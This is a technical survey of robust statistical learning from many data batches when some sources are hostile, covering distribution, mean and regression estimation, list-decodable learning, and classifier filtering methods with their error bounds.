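Jain and Orlitsky could use variances alone, which correspond to t = 2, because they predicted each subset's variance from its own mean. Kamath and colleagues point out that bounding only second moments in the 2019 sum-of-squares argument gives an error of order √(ε/n), or 0.1/√n at ε = 0.01. That argument uses one limit for all subsets, which has to allow 0.25/n because an honest variance can be that high. On a subset of probability 0.01, where honest batches have a variance of only 0.0099/n, the adversary can add 0.24/n unnoticed. It can then place its batches √(0.24/(εn)) from the truth and shift the mean by √(0.24ε/n). Predicting the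 variance from the mean removes most of this slack.

### When the shape of the distribution is known

The main result of Chen and colleagues concerns categories with a natural order. In their example, a seller wants to use data from many groups of customers to learn the highest price they would pay. There may be thousands of possible prices, but the distribution probably has a simple shape, such as one that rises to a single peak and then falls, or one that only decreases. A few polynomial pieces can approximate many such distributions, including monotone, log-concave and Gaussian ones.

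Knowing the shape reduces the number of subsets that matter. If s polynomial pieces of degree at most d describe the distribution, the learner only has to get the probabilities right on unions of about s(d + 1) intervals, and can ignore subsets such as "all the even-numbered prices". The required number of batches then grows as a power of log k instead of a power of k.

Chen and colleagues enforce this restriction inside a semidefinite program by using Haar wavelets, which describe a sequence by comparing neighboring blocks at several scales. A sequence of +1s and −1s that changes sign ℓ times needs at most ℓ·log₂ k + 1 wavelets, and a semidefinite program can encourage this kind of sparsity.

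The same three researchers then combined the wavelets with Jain and Orlitsky's variance comparison in *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches*. The resulting filter runs in polynomial time and needs about (s²d²/ε²)·log³k batches, up to further logarithmic factors. With five linear pieces and a million categories, and ignoring constants, the formula gives 66,000/ε² batches, compared with 1,000,000/ε² when the shape is unknown. With 200 categories, the figures are 3,700/ε² and 200/ε², so knowing the shape doesn't help. It also doesn't help with words or topics, which have no natural order. If the pieces fit the true distribution badly, the misfit adds to the error.

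The 2020 filter also reduces weights instead of deleting batches at random. Every round, it multiplies each batch's weight by one minus the ratio of its score to the highest score, so the batch with the highest score drops to zero weight. The hostile batches together lose more weight than the honest ones. The filter can compute scores directly from the semidefinite program's solution, so it doesn't have to identify a particular subset.

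In experiments with up to 128 categories and about a hundred batches, this filter came close to the oracle when the true distribution had no particular shape. When that distribution was piecewise constant with five pieces, the filter beat the oracle, which was told which batches were honest but was not given the shape. The filter was slow, taking seven to ten minutes per run at 128 categories. In 53 of 480 trials the solver returned an invalid matrix, and the researchers stopped the run and kept the current estimate.

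### One certificate for every subset

In October 2026 Kamath and colleagues published a sum-of-squares estimator that uses polynomials of degree 6, however small ε is, and reaches a total variation error of order ε√(log(1/ε)/n). It needs a number of batches of the same order as Jain and Orlitsky's filter does. The hostile share must be below a small constant, which the proof takes to be less than 1/20.

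The program selects which batches to keep, constructs replacements for the others, and applies the variance comparison to the repaired collection. The actual covariance matrix may exceed the predicted one by at most a diagonal matrix whose entries sum to no more than a constant times ε·log(1/ε)/n.

This single condition covers all 2^k subsets. When a subset is written as a list of signs, as before, each diagonal entry is multiplied by the square of +1 or −1, which is 1, so the diagonal matrix contributes the same total for every subset. Four times any subset's variance gap is therefore at most that total. Honest data also satisfy the condition, because a version of Grothendieck's inequality by Shmuel Friedland and Lek-Heng Lim guarantees a suitable diagonal matrix whose total is at most 4·sinh(π/2), or about 9.2, times the largest gap.

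If honest sources deviate by up to η, the error grows by a term of order η. The developer has to know a bound on η in advance, because the program must loosen its covariance limit by an amount of order η/n + η².

The new estimator runs in polynomial time but is impractical. With 1,000 batches and ten categories, its program has about 11,000 variables and more than 10²¹ products of up to six variables. Jain and Orlitsky's algorithm is the better choice for someone who just wants to filter data. The new estimator's advantage is that its condition is a single mathematical object, with no random deletions or rounding.

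### The price of fast computation

The table compares the methods, omitting constants and, in the fifth row, some logarithms. The error column includes only the error that hostile batches cause.

| Method | Error | Batches needed | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiao and Valiant, subset by subset | ε/√n | (k + n)/ε² | exponential in k |
| Jain and Orlitsky | ε√(log(1/ε)/n) | k/(ε² log(1/ε)) | polynomial |
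| Chen and colleagues, fixed t | ε^(1−1/t)·√(t/n) | polynomial in k | polynomial |
| Chen and colleagues, t = log(1/ε) | ε√(log(1/ε)/n) | polynomial in k^(log(1/ε)) | polynomial in k^(log(1/ε)) |
| *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* | ε√(log(1/ε)/n) | s²d²·log³k/ε² | polynomial |
| Kamath and colleagues | ε√(log(1/ε)/n) | k/(ε² log(1/ε)) | polynomial |

None of the polynomial-time methods removes the factor √log(1/ε). For methods based on variance, the factor arises because the most extreme fraction ε of honest batches fall about √(log(1/ε)/n) from the truth by chance. A filter has to tolerate batches that far out, and the adversary can put all of its batches there. A learner with unlimited time can do better by using the whole histogram of shares, as Qiao and Valiant's algorithm does.

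The 2020 paper suggested that the factor might be unavoidable for fast algorithms, because researchers had found evidence of a similar gap for Gaussian data. Kamath and colleagues have now proved a version of this for batches. Their result concerns *statistical query* algorithms, which have no access to individual batches. They instead query the average of some function over the distribution of batches and receive an answer accurate to within a stated tolerance.

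For any fixed whole number t, and k large enough, an algorithm that gets the error below a constant times ε√(log(1/ε)/n) must either ask a question with a tolerance finer than 2k^(−(t+1)/8) or ask a number of questions exponential in √k. Since t can be arbitrarily large, no fixed polynomial limit on the number and precision of questions is enough. This holds when n is at least log(1/ε). For smaller batches, plain pooling already achieves the best rate the theorem allows. The proof builds hostile batches that make the corrupted data match innocent data on many moments, so simple averages can't separate them.

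This is good evidence that fast algorithms can't avoid the logarithm, though one that inspects batches in some other way still might. In practice the factor √ln(1/ε) is small, at 1.5 for ε = 0.1 and 2.1 for ε = 0.01. A developer would gain much more from a proof with a constant of 5 instead of 100 than from removing this factor.

### Privacy for each contributor

The batches may come from people, such as phone users or data-labeling workers, who don't want the result to reveal what they sent. Contributor-level *differential privacy* limits what the result can reveal by requiring that replacing one person's entire batch change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ρ, or about 10% for ρ = 0.1.

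Kamath and colleagues get this guarantee from the same certificate. They score each candidate distribution by the smallest number of batches the program must discard before it can produce a certificate whose estimate is close to that candidate. Replacing one person's batch changes the score by at most one, because the program can always discard that batch. The algorithm then picks a candidate at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the candidate's score rises, so replacing one batch changes these probabilities only slightly.

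The result is also accurate. When most batches are honest, candidates near the truth have low scores, and candidates far away have high ones, because any certificate that discards few batches must give a good estimate. For a total variation error of τ, the number of contributors needed is of order

k/(τ²n) + k/(τ√n·ρ) + k/ρ,

up to logarithms. With 100 categories, 100 records each, τ = 0.05 and ρ = 1, the three terms are 400, 200 and 100. The first is the cost of learning the distribution at all, so privacy adds 300 contributors to 400, before constants. Earlier methods for this strict form of privacy either took exponential time or needed many more contributors.

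The private algorithm also tolerates hostile batches, provided that τ is at least a constant times ε√(log(1/ε)/n) + η. A developer can therefore protect contributors' privacy and resist sabotage in one computation. But the output can barely depend on any one batch, so it can't show which contributors were hostile. A developer who wants to drop a bad supplier has to examine the batches without the privacy protection.

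## Estimating means and regressions from many small batches

Many records are lists of numbers rather than categories. A record of a customer's message might include its length, the number of links in it and the refund requested. A developer may need the average of each number, or a rule that predicts one number from the others. Batches help with both tasks, but less than with categories, because a single number can be very large.

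### Averages of averages

Suppose each record is a vector of d numbers with unknown mean μ and variance at most 1 in every direction. The learner can replace each batch of n records with its average and treat the N averages as single records, of which a share ε is hostile. Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation with Untrusted Batches*, point out that a standard robust estimator then has an error of order √(ε/n).

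1. The average of n independent records has a variance of at most 1/n in every direction.
2. The learner looks for (1 − ε)N averages whose variance is of order 1/n in every direction. If a share ε of them is hostile and lies a distance D from μ, the hostile ones add about εD² to the variance, so D is at most about 1/√(εn).
3. They shift the overall mean by εD, which is at most about √(ε/n).

For n = 100 and ε = 0.1, this is 0.032, ignoring constants, while a robust estimator on the pooled records has error of order √ε, or 0.32. The method needs on the order of d/ε batches, or about 1,000 for 100-dimensional records. Ordinary sampling error adds √(d/(nN)).

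With categories, the error was about ε/√n, or 0.01 here. The difference comes from rare, large values. In the lower-bound example of Aliakbarpour and colleagues, a record equals √(n/ε) with probability ε/n and zero otherwise. For n = 100 and ε = 0.1, one refund request in 1,000 is for 31.6 and the rest are for zero. The variance is just under 1 and the mean is 0.032. Only about 9.5% of batches contain a non-zero request, so an adversary who can inspect the batches before choosing which tenth to corrupt can replace all of these with zeros. The learner then receives only zeros and can't tell this case from one where the true mean is 0.

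An adversary limited to a fixed set of sources can do the same in reverse. If all honest records are zero, it can put one request for 31.6 into most of its own batches.

The same trick works on categories but does little harm, because hiding a category of probability ε/n changes the total variation distance by only ε/n. When records are numbers, hiding a value of √(n/ε) that occurs with probability ε/n changes the mean by √(ε/n). The learner also can't predict the honest variance of numerical records from their mean, as Jain and Orlitsky's filter does for categories.

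### When honest sources have different means

Honest suppliers have different customers, so their means differ. Aliakbarpour and colleagues let each honest source have its own mean, anywhere within a distance b of the target μ. Their polynomial-time algorithm, which uses the sum-of-squares method, has an error of order

√(ε/n) + b + √(d/(nN)),

and no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The theorem requires ε and b² to be below 0.1.

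As with the honest deviation η, a bias that all the honest sources share can't be detected from the data, so b adds directly to the error. Once n reaches ε/b², larger batches help little. With ε = 0.1 and b = 0.05, that point is 40 records per batch.

The distance b is a different quantity from the honest deviation η. A source that replaces one record in 1,000 with an enormous number is within 0.001 of the target in total variation distance, but its mean can be arbitrarily far from the target's.

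Some disagreement among honest sources reduces the number of batches needed. If the answer will be off by b anyway, the algorithm can discard a share nb² of the batches when that is more than ε, and this looser requirement can be met with fewer batches. For d = 100, n = 100, ε = 0.01 and b = 0.03, the theorem requires about 1,100 batches instead of 10,000, before constants and logarithms. A developer who doesn't know ε or b can try successively smaller guesses and check each result against a little trusted reference data. If the honest batches contain a share α of hostile records, the error is of order √α, however large the batches are.

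### Heavy tails

A bound on the variance still allows quite extreme values. Ng and colleagues studied how the error changes when extreme values are rarer or more common than that, for one-dimensional records and setting privacy aside. They assume that the average of |x − μ|^v is at most 1 for some fixed v above 1. A larger v means lighter tails. Up to logarithmic factors, the hostile batches then add a squared error equal to the larger of

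(ε/n)^(2−2/v) and ε²/n.

The expression with v comes from the refund example. A large value that appears in only a share ε of the batches must have probability ε/n. The moment bound then limits its size to (n/ε)^(1/v), so hiding it shifts the mean by (ε/n)^(1−1/v). The other expression, ε²/n, is the square of the familiar ε/√n and describes hostile batches that resemble ordinary honest ones.

For n = 100 and ε = 0.1, the error is 0.1 at v = 1.5, 0.032 at v = 2, and 0.01 at v = 3 and above, the same as for Gaussian data. A bounded third moment is therefore enough to make the rare-value trick harmless here. In general, the tails stop mattering once ε exceeds about n^(1−v/2). They matter when ε is smaller because an attacker with very few hostile batches achieves almost nothing by hiding them among ordinary ones, and can do more damage with rare values.

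The estimator that Ng and colleagues use splits the batches into two halves and divides the range of possible means into narrow bins. Each batch in one half votes for the bins near its average, and the bin with the most votes gives a rough location. The estimator then averages the other half, after moving any batch average outside a window around that location to the window's nearest edge. For Gaussian data without privacy noise, the window is about 1/√n wide, up to logarithmic factors. Each hostile batch can therefore move its own contribution by only about that much, and all of them together shift the estimated mean by about ε/√n. In the Gaussian case, the estimator doesn't need ε as an input.

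The vote works only with enough batches. In this model, chance decides which batches are hostile, so a small developer can end up with too many hostile ones. With ten vendors and ε = 0.1, at least five are hostile about once in 600 cases, and larger batches don't lower that probability.

### Unequal batches

Real suppliers vary widely in size. For Gaussian data, Ng and colleagues group the batches so that batch sizes within a group differ by at most a factor of two. A group of N′ batches with about n′ records each can alone achieve a squared error of about the larger of 1/(n′N′) and ε²/n′. Ng and colleagues proved that the best group alone does as well as all the data together, up to logarithmic factors, if it contains enough batches for the vote.

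Suppose 100 vendors send 10,000 records each, a million individuals send one record each, and every source is hostile with probability 0.1. Each group sends a million records, so the two sets would be equally useful if no source were hostile. With the hostile sources, the vendors alone give a squared error of about 0.000001, and the individuals alone about 0.01. Adding a billion more individuals would not improve either figure by much, because the individuals' error comes from the hostile tenth.

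This conclusion depends on the attacker not preferring large sources. An adversary that could choose any tenth of all the sources could corrupt about 100,000 of them and would start with the 100 vendors, making the most informative group entirely hostile. A developer who relies on a few large suppliers therefore needs a limit on the hostile share among those suppliers, not just across all sources.

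### Regression as repeated averaging

In linear regression, each record consists of d features x and a number y, where

y = w·x + noise.

The learner must estimate the d unknown weights w, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. It could estimate w from a single source if that source had many more than d records. The harder and more common case is a rater who has scored 20 messages, each with 1,000 features.

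Regression reduces to estimating means. For a candidate w′, each record gives a vector (w′·x − y)x, the gradient of half its squared error. On honest data, the average gradient is zero at w′ = w, and elsewhere it gives the direction in which to adjust w′. The learner can average the gradients within each batch, take a robust mean of the N averages, update w′ and repeat.

Das, Jain and colleagues (2022) note in *Efficient List-Decodable Regression using Batches* that an existing algorithm for single records reaches an error of order σ√(ε/n) when given batch gradients, the same rate as for means. This holds if the hostile share is below a limit that depends on how unevenly the features vary.

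### Returning a list

When most sources are hostile, the learner can use *list-decodable learning* and aim for a short list of estimates with at least one close to the truth. The list needs about 1/h entries, where h = 1 − ε is the honest share. If h = 0.2, for example, the hostile sources can form four groups, each as large as the honest one and perfectly consistent with its own weights, so the list needs at least five entries.

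Batches make such a list more useful. Das and colleagues suggest holding back a few records from each source and using them to pick the entry that fits that source best, which is impossible when each source sends only one record. This works well for personalized predictions, such as film recommendations, where the groups are users with different tastes, but it doesn't tell a developer which group is honest.

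The same algorithms solve *mixed linear regression*, where every source is honest but belongs to one of g groups with different regression weights. Setting h to the smallest group's share gives a list that covers every group.

### What a second record adds

Suppose raters judge random messages that have 100 yes/no features, each present independently with probability 1/2. Half of the raters are honest and approve a message exactly when it has feature 37. The other half are saboteurs who always give the opposite verdict.

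If each rater judges only one message, we can't learn which feature honest raters care about, however many ratings we collect. Every message gets a thumbs up with probability 1/2, whatever its features, so the data would look the same if honest raters cared about feature 12 instead.

Suppose each rater now judges two messages. Honest raters and saboteurs alike give the same verdict twice if both messages have feature 37 or neither does, and different verdicts if only one has it. Any other feature fits this pattern only half the time, so after 20 raters the probability that some wrong feature still fits every pair is 99/2²⁰, or about 1 in 10,600. Forty ratings reduce the problem to two candidates, "approve if feature 37 is present" and "approve if it is absent". The learner has to return a list because the ratings can't be used to tell which candidate is right.

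Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari (2019) proved in *List-Decodable Linear Regression* that mixed regression on uniformly random yes/no features is impossible in general from single records, even without noise.

If each feature and verdict is coded as +1 or −1, honest raters have weights w and saboteurs have weights −w. For a single record, the product yx averages w for honest raters and −w for saboteurs, and these cancel. For two records from the same rater, the matrix y₁y₂x₁x₂ᵀ averages wwᵀ for both groups, because (−w)(−w)ᵀ = wwᵀ.

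### Many tiny batches and a few medium ones

*Meta-learning for mixed linear regression* (Kong, Somani and colleagues, 2020) builds a general method on this identity. With g groups, the matrix averages to the sum of p_j·w_j·w_jᵀ, where p_j is the share of group j and w_j is its weight vector. The method uses the matrix to find the g-dimensional space that contains all the weight vectors, which reduces the problem from d dimensions to g.

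The next step is to group the batches that have the same weights. Fitting each batch separately would still take about g records per batch, but testing whether two batches have the same weights takes only about √g. The method uses this test to cluster some medium-sized batches, then estimates rough weights for each group. Finally, it assigns the small batches to groups, which takes only about log g records per batch, and refines the weights.

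With d = 1,000 features and g = 16 groups of equal size, the method needs about dg² = 256,000 records in small batches, plus 64 batches of four records each, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Fitting one source on its own would take a batch of at least 1,000 records.

A few hostile batches can ruin this method. Kong, Somani and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Meta-learning for Mixed Linear Regression with Small Batches*, fixed this by finding the space more robustly and using sum-of-squares clustering based on higher moments. With moments of order t, each medium batch can have about g^(1/t) records instead of √g, falling to about log g as t increases. However, the total number of records needed in medium batches grows to a power of g proportional to t.

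The robust version tolerates a share of hostile batches of about τ/g, where τ is the target accuracy and g is the number of groups. No method can do much better, because an adversary can aim all its batches at one group that makes up only 1/g of the sources. The step that finds the space tolerates even fewer hostile batches, a share of order 1/g⁴. For 16 groups that is about 1 batch in 65,000, so the method protects against occasional bad batches but not against an adversary who controls a tenth of them.

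Both methods assume that every group has the same input distribution. In the message example, honest raters and saboteurs would have to see the same mix of messages. *Linear Regression using Heterogeneous Data Batches* (Jain, Sen and colleagues, 2023) removes this condition. Inputs can differ between groups and have heavy tails, the groups' weights can be arbitrarily close together, and there can be any number of groups. The algorithm finds the weights of every group that follows a linear rule and makes up at least a share h of the batches.

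The algorithm starts from a randomly chosen medium batch and improves a candidate w′ by gradient descent. At each step, it uses pairs of records from the small batches to find a low-dimensional space that contains the groups' gradients. It then looks for other medium batches whose gradients in that space resemble those of the starting batch, and averages these gradients. It also clips large gradients so that no record has too much influence. Repeating this from somewhat more than 1/h starting batches produces the list.

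For 1,000 features and h = 1/16, the theorem requires about 256,000 batches of two records and 64 batches of four, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In simulations, the algorithm did better than the first method of Kong and colleagues, even under that method's assumptions.

Jain and colleagues allow the remaining groups to label their records in any way, but each of those batches must still consist of independent draws from some fixed distribution, with a limit on how large the inputs can be. These assumptions cover a saboteur who follows a consistent false rule, but not one who reads the other batches and then composes their own batch record by record.

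### Hostile majorities

Das and colleagues do allow that stronger adversary, and let it control most of the sources. When each source supplies only a single record, the problem appears intractable for large d and small h. In *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021) showed that algorithms limited to statistical queries need resources on the order of d raised to a power polynomial in 1/h. Earlier algorithms had similar running times.

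With batches of about 1/h records, the algorithm of Das and colleagues runs in polynomial time. It needs about d/h² honest batches and returns at most 4/h² candidates, one of which is within about σ/√(nh) of the truth, up to logarithmic factors. For 1,000 features and h = 1/16, it needs 256,000 honest batches of 16 records each, out of 4.1 million batches in total, and returns up to 1,024 candidates, one of which has an error of about σ. If each batch holds only one record, no algorithm that returns a list of reasonable length can guarantee an error much below σ/(h√log(1/h)), or roughly 10σ here, even with unlimited data and computing time.

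A batch must have at least 1/h records for the algorithm to rule out candidates far from the truth. Suppose the current candidate is a distance D from the truth, and D is large compared with the noise. The average gradients of honest batches of n records then vary by about D/√n around their mean. The algorithm looks for a cluster of batches that vary no more than this, but the honest ones may make up only a share h of the cluster. The mean of a subset with share h can be up to 1/√h standard deviations from the mean of the whole. So even if the cluster's average gradient is zero, the honest gradient can be as large as D/√(nh). A zero average therefore rules out a candidate at distance D only if nh is greater than 1.

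*Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) avoids this limit by assuming that higher moments of the inputs are also bounded, in a form that a sum-of-squares proof can verify. A small subset then can't have a mean so far from the rest. In the paper's theorem, the factor 1/√h becomes h^(−3/t), where a larger t means a bound on more moments. The batch size can therefore be of order t²·h^(−6/t), which grows more slowly than any chosen power of 1/h if t is large enough.

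In each round, the algorithm produces about 1/h candidates, at least one of which halves the remaining error. It then subtracts each candidate's predictions from the labels and runs the next round on the residuals. Without pruning, the list would grow by a factor of 1/h every round, so the algorithm keeps a candidate only if that candidate fits nearly all of some cluster of about hN batches better than any distant candidate does. Two distant candidates can't both be the better fit for the same batch, so their clusters barely overlap, and only about 1/h candidates can remain.

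The table lists what each method needs, omitting constants and logarithms.

| Method | Records per batch | Amount of data | Hostile sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues, *Meta-learning* | a few; √g in medium batches | dg² records in small batches; g^(3/2) medium batches | none |
| Kong and colleagues, *Robust Meta-learning* | a few; g^(1/t) in medium batches | dg/τ² records in small batches; g^O(t) records in medium ones | a share of about τ/g |
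| Jain and colleagues | 2; the smaller of √g and 1/√h in medium batches | d/h² small batches; the smaller of √g/h and 1/h^(3/2) medium ones | up to 1 − h, if each draws independently from a fixed distribution |
| Das and colleagues | 1/h | d/h² honest batches | any, up to 1 − h |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, *Higher Moments* | t²·h^(−6/t) | (td)^O(t)/h + 1/h³ batches | any, up to 1 − h |

The higher-moment result mainly shows what is possible in principle. For h = 1/16 and t = 12, h^(−6/t) is only 4, but the factor t² raises the batch size to 576, more than the 16 records in the row above. The result allows smaller batches only when honest sources are extremely rare. The number of batches is a bigger obstacle, because the proof's formula for it contains the factor (4td)^(8t), which has about 450 digits for 1,000 features and t = 12.

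An informal argument also suggests that very small batches are not enough against an unrestricted adversary. Suppose 10% of single records are honest. If they were grouped into random pairs, about 1% of the pairs would be entirely honest. An algorithm that found the right weights from pairs with an honest share of 1% would therefore solve the single-record problem with an honest share of 10%. Diakonikolas and colleagues extend this argument to larger batches and conclude that learning from batches much smaller than log(1/h) probably still takes exponential time. Two ratings per person were enough to find feature 37 because the saboteurs all followed one simple rule.

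## Learning a classifier from several sources when some are hostile

A classifier's error on any one message is either 0 or 1, so a few messages can't distort its average error the way a few enormous values can distort a mean. Classification therefore behaves more like estimating category shares than estimating means, and the damage from hostile sources falls back to about ε/√n.

### The limits for a single dataset

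Two classic results cover a learner with one dataset in which a share α of the records is bad. Kearns and Li (1993) studied *malicious noise*, where the adversary controls each record independently with probability α. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002) studied *nasty noise*, also called strong contamination, where the adversary reads all the data before choosing which records to corrupt. The best error a learner can guarantee is α/(1 − α) under malicious noise and 2α under nasty noise, as restated in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025). For α = 0.1, these are 0.11 and 0.2. More data doesn't lower these limits, even if one rule in the hypothesis class classifies every clean record correctly.

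Suppose one message template makes up 20% of all traffic, and two candidate rules disagree only about whether it is spam. A nasty adversary with α = 0.1 flips the label on half of the copies. The learner then sees the template labeled both ways equally often, and if it picks the wrong rule, it misclassifies 20% of messages. A malicious adversary with the same α can't choose which copies to alter, but it can add its own. If the template makes up a ninth of honest messages, and honest messages are nine-tenths of the dataset, then honest copies of the template are a tenth of all records. The adversary adds the same number of copies with the opposite label, and a learner that picks the wrong rule misclassifies 1/9 of honest messages, or about 11%.

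A learner can reduce its error by answering at random on the disputed template. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proved that randomized answers halve the malicious-noise limit, to 0.056 in this example. Under nasty noise, randomizing lowers the limit from 2α to 3α/2. The limit falls further, to α, if the learner has a large enough set of clean unlabeled inputs or if the adversary can change only labels. All these limits remain proportional to α, however much data the learner has.

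The simplest learner, *empirical risk minimization*, picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the dataset. It already reaches the two classic limits, but Blanc and colleagues note that a brute-force search for that rule is usually too slow.

### What pooling costs

Konstantinov and colleagues proved that a learner who pools its sources runs into the same kind of limit. Their theorem covers any hypothesis class with two rules that agree on one input and disagree on another. For any learner that merges the batches first, some distribution and some fixed-set adversary push the error above

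ε/(8(1 − ε))

with probability greater than 1/20. The theorem holds for any number of sources and any batch size, and it applies even if the learner runs a robust method on the merged data.

Take 20 vendors who send 10,000 labeled messages each, four of them hostile, so that ε = 0.2 and the bound is 0.031. In the proof, the disputed template has probability ε/(2(1 − ε)), or 12.5% here. The 16 honest vendors send about 20,000 copies of it. The hostile vendors have 40,000 records to fill, so they can send exactly as many copies with the opposite label. The merged dataset then looks the same whichever label is right. In one of the two cases, the learner misclassifies 12.5% of messages at least about half the time. (The theorem's weaker figures have to cover tiny batches too, where the number of copies varies more.)

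This attack is easy to spot when the batches are kept separate, because sixteen vendors label the template one way and four label it the other way. Those four also send it four times as often.

### A distance based on error rates

The learner of Konstantinov and colleagues compares two batches by their *discrepancy distance*, which is the largest gap, over all rules in the hypothesis class, between a rule's error rate on one batch and its error rate on the other. If the rule "spam if more than three links" misclassifies 5% of one vendor's messages and 30% of another's, the discrepancy is at least 0.25.

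Discrepancy never exceeds the total variation distance between the two batches and can be far smaller. Two honest batches may have no message in common, which puts them at the maximum total variation distance, but uniform convergence guarantees that every link-counting rule has nearly the same error rate on both. If u(n) is the largest likely gap, over all rules, between a rule's error rate on n honest records and its true error rate, then two honest batches of n records have a discrepancy of at most 2u(n).

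The method has three steps.

1. Compute the discrepancy between every pair of batches.
2. Trust a source if its discrepancy from at least half of the other sources is at most 2u(n).
3. Pool the trusted batches and pick the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on them.

Measuring the discrepancy between two batches is itself a training problem. The developer flips every label in the first batch, merges it with the second and looks for the rule that best fits the mixture. A rule that fits well classifies the second batch correctly and the first incorrectly, so a good fit means a large discrepancy. Twenty vendors form 190 pairs, and each pair needs a run in both directions, which makes 380 training runs.

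### Why the filter works

With high probability, all 16 honest vendors are within 2u(n) of one another, so each has at least 15 close neighbors among the 19 other vendors. The filter requires only 10, so it keeps every honest vendor.

The filter may keep hostile vendors too, but they can't do much harm. To be kept, a hostile vendor also needs 10 close neighbors, and only three of the other vendors are hostile, so at least seven of those neighbors are honest, though the proof needs only one. Any rule's error rate on the hostile batch is within 2u(n) of its error rate on an honest neighbor's batch, which is within u(n) of its true error rate. The error rate on the hostile batch is therefore within 3u(n) of the true one.

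In the trusted pool, the honest batches together misstate a rule's error by at most u((1 − ε)Nn), because they act as one large honest dataset. The hostile ones add at most 3ε·u(n). The learner might underestimate the error of the rule it picks and overestimate that of the best rule, so both amounts count twice. The excess error is at most

2u((1 − ε)Nn) + 6ε·u(n).

The learner doesn't need to know ε, as long as ε is below 1/2. If no source is hostile, the second term is zero and the learner does as well as it would with plain pooling. A rejection is also evidence that a vendor is hostile, because the filter rejects an honest vendor with probability at most δ if all honest vendors draw from the same distribution. Honest vendors with different customers don't meet that condition, so the filter may reject them.

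### Twenty vendors with 10,000 records each

For many hypothesis classes u(n) shrinks like 1/√n. Against a fixed-set adversary, the excess error is then of order

1/√((1 − ε)Nn) + ε/√n,

up to logarithms, which is close to the known rates for Byzantine training. Against a flexible-set adversary, the second term becomes ε^(1/4)/√n. An insider chooses which batches to replace after seeing all of them, so the proof has to cover every possible set of honest sources at once. Konstantinov and colleagues believe that the fourth root is a product of their proof and not of the problem.

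For the 20 vendors, the first term is 1/√160,000 = 0.0025 and the second is 0.2/100 = 0.002, for a total of 0.0045. A single honest source gives 1/√10,000 = 0.01. On these figures, an honest party gains by sharing its data, even when a fifth of the other contributors are hostile.

The constants change this picture. The full bound for a fixed-set adversary is

4R_all + 6√(ln(4/δ)/(2(1 − ε)Nn)) + ε·(18√(ln(4N/δ)/(2n)) + 12R_max).

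The *Rademacher complexity* of the rules measures how well they can fit random labels. R_all is this complexity on all the honest data together, and R_max is its largest value on any single batch. The table leaves out these complexity terms and sets δ = 0.05.

| 10,000 records per source | Rate without constants | Bound with constants |
|---|---|---|
| 20 sources, none hostile | 0.0022 | 0.020 |
| 20 sources, 3 hostile, fixed set | 0.0039 | 0.073 |
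| 20 sources, 4 hostile, fixed set | 0.0045 | 0.091 |
| 20 sources, 4 hostile, flexible set | 0.0092 | 0.107 |
| one source, known to be honest | 0.01 | 0.081 |

With four hostile vendors, the guarantee is slightly worse than that of one honest source. Both bounds shrink like 1/√n, so larger batches don't reverse the order, but a more flexible hypothesis class can. If the Rademacher complexity on m records is c/√m, the missing terms add 0.034c for the 20 vendors and 0.04c for the single source, so using all 20 vendors gives the better guarantee once c exceeds about 1.6. The comparison matters most to an organization that trusts its own records, such as a hospital. A developer who buys all its data doesn't know which vendor is honest, so it can't choose the single honest source in the last row of the table.

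A bound of 0.091 on excess error is a weak guarantee. If the best spam filter in the class misclassifies 3% of messages, the learned filter could misclassify about 12%, not counting complexity terms. Lowering the bound to 0.01 would require about 834,000 records from each vendor. Adding vendors barely helps, since the bound is still 0.089 with 1,000 vendors, a fifth of them hostile.

The filter's cutoff is equally loose. Without the complexity terms, 2u(n) is 0.115 here. For any one rule, the difference between the error rates on two honest batches of this size has a standard deviation of at most 0.007. A vendor could flip a tenth of its labels and still pass the filter. In *FLEA*, Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) call the earlier algorithm "mostly of theoretical interest" because it drops only sources it can identify with certainty and needs impractically large training sets.

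FLEA ranks sources instead of applying a fixed cutoff. For each source, it computes a chosen quantile, such as the median, of that source's distances to the others, then keeps the sources with the lowest values. The calculation uses no constant from a proof, but the filter keeps roughly a preset share of the sources, so it drops some even when all are honest.

FLEA also compares batches on fairness, because a hostile vendor could leave overall accuracy almost unchanged and still make a classifier approve one group of people more often than another. Iofinova and colleagues added a second distance, which takes the gap in approval rates between groups under a given rule and measures how much that gap differs between two batches, using the rule for which it differs most. A third distance compares the sizes of the groups. The researchers proved that, with enough data, the filter protects both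 accuracy and fairness if fewer than half of the sources are hostile.

### How much damage is unavoidable

Konstantinov and colleagues also proved a lower bound. For every learner, some distribution and fixed-set adversary push the error above ε/(8n) with probability greater than 1/20, even when a perfect rule exists.

The proof uses a rare message with probability ε/(2n), which is 1 in 100,000 for the 20 vendors. The 16 honest batches contain 1.6 copies on average, so usually no more than four of them include it. For each batch that does, a hostile vendor submits a copy with the rare message's label flipped. Any remaining hostile vendors send only common messages. Each batch that supports one label is then matched by a batch that supports the other. Only larger batches help the learner. Adding sources doesn't, because the number of hostile vendors grows along with the number of batches that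 contain the message.

For the 20 vendors, ε/(8n) is 2.5 in a million, while the ε/√n in the upper bound is 0.002, which is 800 times as large. Concurrent work by Jain and Orlitsky closes most of this gap by proving that hostile sources can force an excess error of order ε/√n, with probability at least 1/2, even if the learner has infinitely many batches.

The larger bound comes from messages on which honest labels vary. Suppose honest vendors label a certain message spam either 49.93% or 50.07% of the time. As in Qiao and Valiant's two worlds, an adversary with a fifth of the sources can make batches of 10,000 such labels look the same in both cases. If all traffic were this message, choosing the label that honest vendors use less often would raise the classifier's error rate by 0.5007 − 0.4993 = 0.0014, which is ε/√(2n).

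Noise-free labels are much harder to fake. Every honest batch that contains the disputed message supports the same label, so the adversary must rely on messages that most batches lack. *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?* (Qiao, 2018) gives a method that uses this consistency. It assumes that at most a tenth of the sources are hostile and searches for a group of at least 90% of the sources whose labels a single rule fits perfectly. The honest sources form such a group, so the search succeeds, and any group it finds is mostly honest. A rule with a true error well above 1/n would make a mistake on most honest batches, so it couldn't fit the whole group.

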